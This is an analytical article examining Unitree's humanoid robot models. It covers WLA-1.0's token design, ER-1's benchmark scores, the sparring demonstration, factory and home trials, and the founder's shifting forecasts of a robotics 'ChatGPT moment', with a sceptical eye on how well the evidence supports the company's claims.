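WLA-1.0 also represents movement as tokens, in three streams: the position and angle of the hands, the joints of the fingers or gripper, and the joints of the lower body. Tokens for the same moment enter the network together, so it can learn that a long reach goes with a lean at the waist.

Unitree makes the tokens by residual vector quantisation, which stores a rough version of a movement and then a series of corrections. At each stage, the program picks the closest entry from a list and passes on what is left:

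new remainder = old remainder − closest entry in this stage's list

If a joint's target is 0.83 radians and the first list contains multiples of 0.5, the closest entry is 1.0, which leaves a remainder of −0.17. If the second list runs from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.1, the closest entry to that remainder is −0.2, which leaves 0.03. The two tokens together represent 0.8 radians. Real systems do this for a whole stretch of movement at once, using lists learned in training.

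The leftover 0.03 radians would put a hand 40 centimetres from the joint about 1.2 centimetres off target. For precise work, WLA-1.0 therefore has an action expert, its version of an action head, which outputs continuous commands instead of tokens. The action expert uses MMDiT, a design also found in image generators that turn noise into pictures, so it probably produces movement much like the flow-matching heads described earlier. The reasoning model has 4 billion of WLA-1.0's 6 billion parameters, leaving about 2 billion for the action expert and other additions.

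One of the streams covers the lower body, so WLA-1.0 plans leg movements in more detail than GR00T N1.7, which leaves the legs to a separate controller. 电科技 reports that the same weights also keep the robot balanced. That may be an overstatement, because TANGO also outputs leg angles but leaves balance to a motion tracker. Unitree may likewise run a fast controller underneath WLA-1.0.

The design supports the narrower reading of "a single model" in the July announcement, which is that the same weights do every task. Unitree also calls WLA-1.0 "a single model" in an English caption that the Dominican news site Acento carried, even though WLA-1.0 is a reasoning network with an action expert attached.

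### 64 tasks without a success rate

Unitree demonstrated WLA-1.0 on 54 tabletop tasks and 10 whole-body tasks, using two-fingered grippers and two types of five-fingered hand. The tabletop tasks include folding towels, charging batteries and packing a pencil case. The whole-body tasks include making a bed, tidying shoes and putting folders in a cabinet.

金融界's *宇树科技开源人形机器人基础模型，可驱动机器人完成64项全身移动和桌面操作任务* (2026) gives the most elaborate published description of a task, in which the robot takes out the rubbish. The robot walks to a coffee table, picks up a water bottle and bends to drop it into a rubbish bag. It lifts the bag with its right hand, passes it to its left and walks to a pedal bin. It then presses the pedal with its right foot, holds the lid open with its right hand and drops the bag in with its left. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so the details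 are worth checking against the video. If they are right, this chore requires more coordination than anything in the July video, because the robot must balance mostly on one leg while using both hands.

At least some of the footage is sped up. One tabletop clip is labeled as running at twice normal speed and showing the robot acting autonomously. Disclosing the speed is an improvement on what is known of the July video.

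Unitree trained UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3 on about 2,500 hours of recordings from real robots, roughly seven times as much as it used for UnifoLM-VLA-0. The data includes Unitree's own open datasets and public ones such as BitRobot-HIW-500, which Unitree released with BitRobot and Hugging Face. That dataset contains over 500 hours of people teleoperating a G1 in real homes. This variety should help a robot cope with unfamiliar rooms more than extra hours in one laboratory would.

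It is unknown whether it helped, because Unitree has published no success rates, trial counts or tests on unseen objects for WLA-1.0. The company claims generalization "across tasks and end effectors" (grippers or hands). On the available evidence, this means one set of weights handles many tasks and several types of hand. Unitree hasn't shown that the robot can fold a towel it has never seen, or use a hand that was missing from its training. 电科技 points out that Unitree ran all 64 tasks on its own G1, so there is no data on how the model performs on another company's robot.

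According to 金融界, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that many robot models can reach 100 percent success in a fixed setting with enough data, but that success drops sharply when the objects or surroundings change slightly. The robot could therefore fail in most kitchens even if all 64 videos are genuine.

Measuring the success rate would take little effort compared with collecting the data. Ten attempts at each task would make 640 trials, enough to estimate an overall success rate of about 80 percent to within roughly three percentage points. At three minutes per attempt, including time to reset the scene, the trials would take 32 hours, or just over 1 percent of the time spent recording. Repeating them with new objects in a different room would take another 32 hours and show how well the model handles unfamiliar conditions, which would be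 more useful to know.

Outsiders could not repeat the 64 tasks when the model came out because Unitree had not yet released the full model's base weights. They could test the released parts on scene understanding and predicting changes.

### UnifoLM-ER-1-4B and its benchmark scores

ER stands for embodied reasoning, which here means working out where things are and how they relate in space, so that a robot can act on them. Unitree trained the model from Qwen3-VL-4B on more than 5 million examples. The tasks included pointing at things in pictures, locating objects in three dimensions, predicting paths and answering questions about several images at once. Unitree mixed in ordinary images and text to preserve the model's general abilities.

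The company reports results on 16 benchmarks. ER-1 came first among the open models in the comparison on seven of them. It also beat the much larger GPT-6 Astra on several, including Where2Place (82.0 against 69.0) and EmbSpatial (88.9 against 83.3). 中金在线's *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界”* (2026) and 电科技 give further scores:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | ER-1's score |
|---|---|---|
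| Where2Place | Point to a free spot that fits a description | 82.0 |
| PixMo-Point | Point to the thing a phrase describes | 73.8 |
| EmbSpatial | Choose the right answer about where objects are | 88.9 |
| VSR | Judge whether a sentence about positions is true of a picture | 88.1 |

These are good results for a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough that it might run on a robot's own computer. But the comparison is not controlled. According to a footnote to Unitree's table, the other models' scores come from their developers' reports, published papers, or tests through the models' official interfaces, so prompts and settings may differ between models. ER-1's score of 93.4 on BLINK, another of its seven wins, averages only two of that benchmark's subtasks.

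ER-1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 13 points on Where2Place, but that benchmark has only 100 pictures. If each counted as one right or wrong answer, the margin of error on the difference between the two models would be about 12 points. ER-1's smaller lead on EmbSpatial is less likely to be due to chance because that benchmark has over 3,600 questions, though a difference in prompts could still account for part of it.

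### From a point in a picture to an object on a table

Each Where2Place item has a photograph and a description of an empty place, such as "the free space between the cup and the bowl". The model marks one or more points in the photograph, and the score is the share of points that fall inside the area human annotators outlined as correct.

A robot that has to put a plate there needs more than a point. It has to know how far away the spot is, because a point in a picture only fixes a direction. For a simple camera, the distance to the left or right of the centre line is

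sideways distance = pixels from the centre × distance from the camera ÷ focal length in pixels

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point 120 pixels from the image centre and 1 metre away is 20 centimetres to the side. If the robot estimates the distance as 1.1 metres, it will reach 2 centimetres too far sideways and 10 centimetres too far forward. The G1's depth camera can measure the distance, but shiny plates and glasses often cause errors in such sensors.

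Where2Place also doesn't account for the size of the object. A point 2 centimetres from the edge of a table lies in free space and would count as correct, but a plate 25 centimetres across, centred on that point, would stick out more than 10 centimetres over the edge, and a light knock could tip it off. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the robot can find a path for its arm, lower the plate to the right height and let go without dragging it.

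Tests on real robot arms show that a model can understand a task and still handle objects poorly. 中金在线 reports results from Robocurve, an independent benchmark platform, in which general-purpose models controlled an arm. Told to put a block in a bowl, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 8. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell to 10 percent when it had to fit a puzzle piece into its slot, which may require placing the piece within a few millimetres, whereas the block could be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl. ER-1's higher score on Where2Place doesn't mean that a robot using it would do better than GPT-6 Astra at either task, and Unitree has not reported such a test.

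### UnifoLM-X2-1.0 and the sparring video

Three days before releasing WLA-1.0, Unitree posted a 38-second video of a G1 sparring with a human boxer. The robot raises its fists to block a punch. When the boxer kicks, it steps back, steadies itself and punches back. A caption describes the footage as real and not sped up, and no remote control or virtual-reality headset is visible. Unitree calls this the world's first fully autonomous humanoid fighting driven in real time by a world model.

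The world model's forecasts include the opponent's reactions, according to 潮新闻's *首次实现全自主搏击 宇树科技发布世界模型驱动人形机器人* (2026). Unitree has not disclosed the model's size, its training data, how far ahead it predicts, or whether it predicts images or something simpler, such as the positions of the boxer's limbs.

Fighting is a good test of prediction because it leaves little time to react. A jab at 6 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A robot with UniAct's delay of about a quarter of a second would still be processing the picture when the fist arrived, so it would have to anticipate the punch from the boxer's shoulder or stance. But the boxer may have punched slowly or in a familiar pattern, and a simpler controller that reacts to an approaching fist could produce similar blocks. Unitree could make a stronger case for prediction by running the robot with its predictions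 switched off, or by publishing the predictions beside the real footage, as it did for UnifoLM-WMA-0.

The company says the result demonstrates the basic feasibility of large-scale deployment of humanoids driven by world models, but a 38-second clip can't support that claim. 电科技 is more cautious, noting that the opponent's moves and the venue were relatively controlled.

The sparring video is still better evidence than the July one that a Unitree robot can respond to sudden changes, because it shows a person deliberately interfering with the robot, which no account of the July video describes. But a sparring robot can dodge or hit back, whereas a care robot whose arm bumps into someone has to yield gently and keep hold of the medicine. The video gives no evidence of how well Unitree's household models would do that.

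### Speech, hearing and the link to OminiA-0.3

WLA-1.0 does not appear to accept speech, so a robot running it would need a separate speech recogniser to take spoken requests. 中金在线 describes the model's inputs as images together with a task description or movements, and Qwen3-VL, on which Unitree built it, takes text, images and video but not sound. Google DeepMind (2026) lists audio among the inputs of its robot reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2, published ten days after OminiA-0.3, but that model outputs only text and needs another system to move the robot.

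This makes it harder to treat WLA-1.0 as simply the next version of OminiA-0.3. If OminiA-0.3 processes sound directly, Unitree dropped the model's most distinctive feature seven weeks later, which would suggest two separate projects. If OminiA-0.3 receives text from a speech recogniser, WLA-1.0 could take over seeing and moving with little change to the rest of the system. Unitree could probably reproduce much of the July video with the September models, a speech recogniser and a speech synthesiser. WLA-1.0 already tidies a sofa and puts clothes in a washing machine, and ER-1 should be able to answer a question about the colour of a cushion. It's less clear how these models would reproduce the halt at "stop", since coverage of WLA-1.0 doesn't mention interrupting the robot.

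Accounts of the September releases don't mention a later version of OminiA-0.3, though one may have followed since, perhaps under another name.

The company did improve the robot's hearing. The G1+ has six microphones, four at the front and two at the back, compared with four on the G1. They are designed to pick up distant voices, reduce noise and work out where a sound comes from. An array can locate a sound because it reaches the nearer microphone first:

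time difference = spacing between microphones × sin(angle) ÷ speed of sound

The angle is measured from straight ahead. If two microphones are 15 centimetres apart, a voice straight ahead reaches both at once, while a voice directly to one side reaches the nearer one about 0.44 milliseconds earlier. Pairs at the front and back can also help the robot tell whether a voice is in front of it or behind it.

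In a home, this could help a robot turn towards the person speaking or ignore a television across the room. The G1+ also has a movable neck, so it can look at a speaker without turning its whole body. But better microphones would help a speech recogniser as much as they would help an omni-modal model, so they aren't evidence of which one Unitree uses. 电科技 notes that the G1+ announcement covered only hardware, not an AI model.

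Unitree's spending plans suggest that more models will follow. According to 潮新闻, the company raised 4.2 billion yuan when it listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on 19 August 2026, and has assigned 48 percent of it to developing robot models. Wang says the AI team mostly works on getting robots to do jobs in homes and factories. 中金在线 describes the plan as a loop in which Unitree trains models in the cloud, runs them on the robots and collects new data from the robots in use. This data could help robots handle unfamiliar rooms, but collecting it in a care setting might also mean recording people in their bedrooms.

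## How Unitree's robots perform outside the videos

Unitree has not released OminiA-0.3, so G1 owners cannot run it, and no outside trial of the model is known. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, gave the fullest account of how the company's robots behave in ordinary settings when he spoke at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, a month after the OminiA-0.3 video. Reporters at the conference and market researchers add a little more.

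| Observation | Result | Was OminiA-0.3 running? |
|---|---|---|
| Movement generated from speech | A few seconds' delay; movements vary | Apparently not; this system could not do chores |
| Tidying a meeting room | Works, but slowly | Unknown; Wang did not name the model |
| Fetching a medicine box | Robot answers and acts | Probably, judging by the dialogue |
| Factory trials | Less efficient than people | Unknown; the trials began in 2024 |
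| Experiments in home settings | No results published | Unknown |
| Unitree's conference booth | Boxing, dancing and table tennis | No sign of it |
| Folding a shirt at a conference booth | Failed after several minutes | Unknown; the report does not name the robot's maker |

### Speech, tidying and medicine boxes

*王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻* (网易智能, 2026) transcribes a speech in which Wang showed recordings and commented on them. In one, a robot follows spoken commands, such as holding both arms out, walking forward a few steps and returning. Once the person finishes speaking, the system recognises the words, sends them to a cloud server, generates a movement there, checks it and passes it to the robot. Wang said this takes a few seconds and that the same sentence can produce slightly different movements on different days. The variation may be harmless, but testers need more trials to establish how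 reliable the robot is.

Wang said the system was based on a "multimodal end-to-end model", although it recognises speech in a separate step. Unitree may have used "omni-modal" just as loosely in July, so OminiA-0.3 could also have a separate speech recogniser.

This system produced only movements. DoNews' *王兴兴：机器人的进化速度正在大幅提升，未来可能超出预估* (2026) describes the system that does chores as a newer version. If so, OminiA-0.3 may also depend on a cloud server and have some of the same delay, which would be hard to reconcile with Unitree's claim of "real-time" interaction.

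The recording of the medicine boxes closely matches the July video. The robot again counts three boxes in the same colours and offers to move the blue one from the third level. According to press accounts in July, the user asked for the blue box on the third level, but in the transcript the user asks only for "the medicine box", and the robot supplies the colour and the level. The transcript may leave out an earlier request. If it doesn't, the robot may have learned that this chore always involves the blue box, and asking it for the red one would test this.

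For the meeting room, Unitree recorded training data in one room and taught a single model to tidy it from any starting mess, switching between seven or eight tasks. Wang said the robot is slow and not very smooth because it has to run the model at every step. He described the film as a single unedited take in which the robot finishes its work despite interference. That makes it better evidence than separate clips, but the robot was working in the room it had trained in, and Wang gave no times or success rates.

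A slow robot is less of a problem in a meeting room than in a home, because it can tidy an empty office overnight, but someone waiting for medicine needs it soon.

### The last few centimetres

Success rates that approach 100 percent in a fixed setting drop sharply after a small change to the objects or surroundings. Wang said this happens because the robot usually gets the overall movement right but fails in the last few centimetres or millimetres. Its camera measures positions imperfectly and its hand never arrives exactly where the model sent it, whereas a language model passes exact symbols from one step to the next.

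A small error in hand position can have a large effect. Suppose a grip works only if the hand lands within 10 millimetres of the right spot, and the errors follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 4 millimetres, the grip works about 99 percent of the time. At 12 millimetres, it works only about 60 percent of the time, though a viewer might hardly notice the difference on film.

But physical error can't be the whole explanation. The robot in the simulated LIBERO-PRO tests described earlier has no worn joints or faulty cameras, yet π0.5 still failed more than half the time when objects swapped places. A more precise arm would not help a model that has memorised where objects are.

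### Trials in factories and homes

Unitree began working with car factories in 2024, and it also uses robots for simple jobs in its own plants. Wang said the company was not expanding the trials because the robots can do some basic assembly, but less efficiently than people, and need retraining for every new task. In October the company was still running pilots, according to China Daily.

A single model can handle many tasks, as Unitree claims, and still need retraining on new recordings before it can do a chore that wasn't in its training data. That would make the robot much less useful to a household than the phrase "diverse home-care and wellness tasks" suggests.

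China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) reports that Unitree's AI team is also experimenting in household settings. Unitree has not published how many robots are in these trials, how long the trials have run or how often the robots need help. *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, a Reuters report by Baptista, Park and Chen, quotes Wang as saying the company is "lagging behind" in putting such models to practical use.

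Some competitors have been more specific. CTech's *China’s humanoid robot race is moving from demos to deployment* reports that Robotera has more than 100 parcel-sorting robots in 15 warehouses. In The Standard's *China robot makers flock to Beijing show seek path to mass adoption*, a sales representative says they are 85 percent as effective as a human worker. These are sellers' figures, and sorting parcels is much easier than housework. The robot Robotera showed does only one task, and its humanoid torso is mounted on a wheeled base, so it doesn't have to balance on legs.

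X Square Robot is a closer comparison to OminiA-0.3 because it concentrates on household chores. According to CTech, its longest home trial so far lasted a month, and the company is testing robots in several hundred households during 2026. It has not said how well the robots perform, but a month in one home would expose a robot to far more variety than a filmed demonstration.

### On the conference floor

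*From robot dogs to helpers, China puts robotics ambitions on display* (Castillo, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a robot at one booth that still could not fold a shirt after several minutes. Castillo doesn't name the robot's maker, so the failure can't count against Unitree. At Unitree's booth, robots boxed and danced, and one played table tennis with a person.

Folding a shirt is harder than putting clothes in a basket, which the robot does in the July video, because the robot has to find the shirt's edges and track them as the cloth moves. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes robots from the Beijing company Galbot folding clothes, fetching goods and making breakfast at the same event. Neither report gives the number of attempts, so together they show only that success varies.

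Visitors to a live demonstration also see the failures, which an edited film can leave out. None of the known reports from the conference mentions Unitree's robots doing household chores live. The company may simply have thought that boxing would draw a bigger crowd than slow tidying.

### Who buys humanoids

Large sales could produce plenty of independent evidence of how the robots perform, depending on what buyers do with them. Unitree and its Chinese competitor AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales to more than double in 2026, to around 28,000. Baptista and colleagues report that most of Unitree's customers are universities and research institutions, according to the prospectus it published for investors before its stock-market listing. Such buyers often write their own software, so their results are weak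 evidence of how well Unitree's models work.

Market researchers disagree about how humanoid robots are used across the industry. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites Smart Analytics Global, which puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, performance, data production and research together at more than 60 percent. The two figures can't both be right if the firms use the same categories.

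Much of the disagreement may come from "data factories", where people operate robots to record training data. Counterpoint groups data production with research, but another firm could count the same robots as industrial. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, estimates that 50 to 70 percent of the humanoids produced this year could go to data factories, according to The Standard. If so, at least half of this year's humanoids would be used to collect training data rather than to do useful work.

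Independent testing may also become harder in the United States. In July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds. American laboratories such as the Stanford group behind HomeBody may therefore be unable to buy Unitree's later models.

### Testing for a "ChatGPT moment"

Wang's threshold for a "ChatGPT moment" is a robot that can complete about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings, without training in those settings beforehand. He gave this threshold at a Shanghai forum in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’*. Three months earlier, *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) reported a simpler test, in which a robot hands a bottle of water to someone sitting among many people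 in an unfamiliar place. The newer test is better because a company could pass the older one by training a robot specifically to deliver bottles.

The target still doesn't specify who chooses the tasks, how long the robot may take or whether a broken plate counts as failure. It is also less demanding than it sounds, because a robot could meet it by completing 80 percent of tasks in four homes out of five and none in the fifth, an overall success rate of only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8).

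To test a robot in one home, the residents could list everything they might ask of it, and testers could draw tasks from the list at random. As calculated earlier, 14 successes in 14 tasks would give 95 percent confidence that the robot succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. But a robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time would pass this test only about half the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. Requiring 45 successes in 50 tasks gives about the same confidence, and the same robot would pass 96 percent of the time.

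The homes also need to be a random sample. Passing in at least 21 of 22 homes would be enough to show that the robot reaches the standard in 80 percent of homes. The full test would have 1,100 tasks, and a robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time in every home would have about an 80 percent chance of passing. At five minutes a task, the test would take about 92 hours, which a company of Unitree's size could easily manage. No robot maker is known to have published such a test.

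### Forecasts from July to October

TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026) reported Wang's July forecast three days after Unitree released the OminiA-0.3 video. He had already given a similar one in April, according to CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026). Converting the forecasts to dates makes them easier to compare:

| When Wang spoke | Forecast | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
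| August 2025 | 1 to 5 years | August 2026 to August 2030 | Liu and Qiao |
| April 2026 | 2 to 3 years | April 2028 to April 2029 | CGTN |
| July 2026 | 2 to 3 years at the earliest | Mid-2028 or later | TechNews |
| August 2026 | 2 to 3 years at the fastest, 5 to 10 at the slowest | August 2028 to August 2036 | Baptista and colleagues |
| October 2026 | 1 to 2 years | October 2027 to October 2028 | China Daily |

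Between August and October, Wang moved the latest date in his forecast almost eight years earlier. He credited OpenAI's GPT-6 and said that GPT-7, due next year, might completely solve the current bottlenecks. He said Unitree was testing GPT-6 on various robots with "actually very good" results, but gave no figures. In the same remarks he was less definite about large-scale use, saying Unitree could very likely solve the remaining problems "in the next few years".

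Wang's enthusiasm has some independent support, because HomeBody's developers filmed GPT-6 Astra directing a G1 through household tasks. But in August he had blamed failures on the last few centimetres, and better understanding does not necessarily make a hand more precise. In the Robocurve tests, GPT-6 Astra nearly always put a block in a bowl but rarely fitted a puzzle piece into its slot. The October forecast is therefore more convincing for planning than for handling objects.

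GPT-6 could still help with precision indirectly by speeding up the development of control software. In August Wang presented a plan for this, called "physical AI robot self-evolution V1.0". An advanced AI model would search for research papers and open-source designs, write control code and test it in a simulator. Engineers would then run the code on a real robot. AI and people would score the results, and the model would use the scores to write a better version.

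Wang said coding agents are already quite good at programming simple learning algorithms, but the full loop is still at the research stage, and Unitree hasn't published any results from it. Simulation can run faster than real time, but errors in the last few millimetres show up in tests on real robots, which can't be sped up that way. An AI scorer could also approve a grip that looks firm on camera but is about to slip, so the human scores will probably matter most for delicate tasks.

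### Reasons for scepticism

Unitree's shares closed 460 percent above their issue price on 19 August, the day before Wang's speech. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they fell about 19 percent on the day he spoke. The timing doesn't show that the speech caused the fall, since share prices often swing after such a debut.

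The listing gives Wang a reason to sound optimistic, so his criticisms of his own robots are more believable than his forecasts. He had little to gain by telling new investors that the machines are inefficient and need retraining. Stieler called him "notably sober" about current capabilities. The October forecast favours the company, and so does crediting GPT-6, because better models from other companies would make Unitree's hardware more useful.

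The Next Web criticises the August forecast for being so wide that almost any outcome would fit it, and says current robots can't be trusted to load an unfamiliar dishwasher. Zhang Guibing, who heads the robotics division of the car maker Chery, thinks humanoids could take about a decade to mature before they are adopted rapidly. Galbot's founder, Wang He, expects robots to do 70 to 80 percent of everyday tasks without special training by 2028, though he has a commercial interest because he sells robots.

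In its filing for the listing, Unitree said it plans to develop a general-purpose model for humanoids by 2030 that can handle new scenes, instructions, actions and tasks, according to Notebookcheck's *Beyond kung fu*. That is at least a year after the latest date implied by Wang's most recent forecast, from October.
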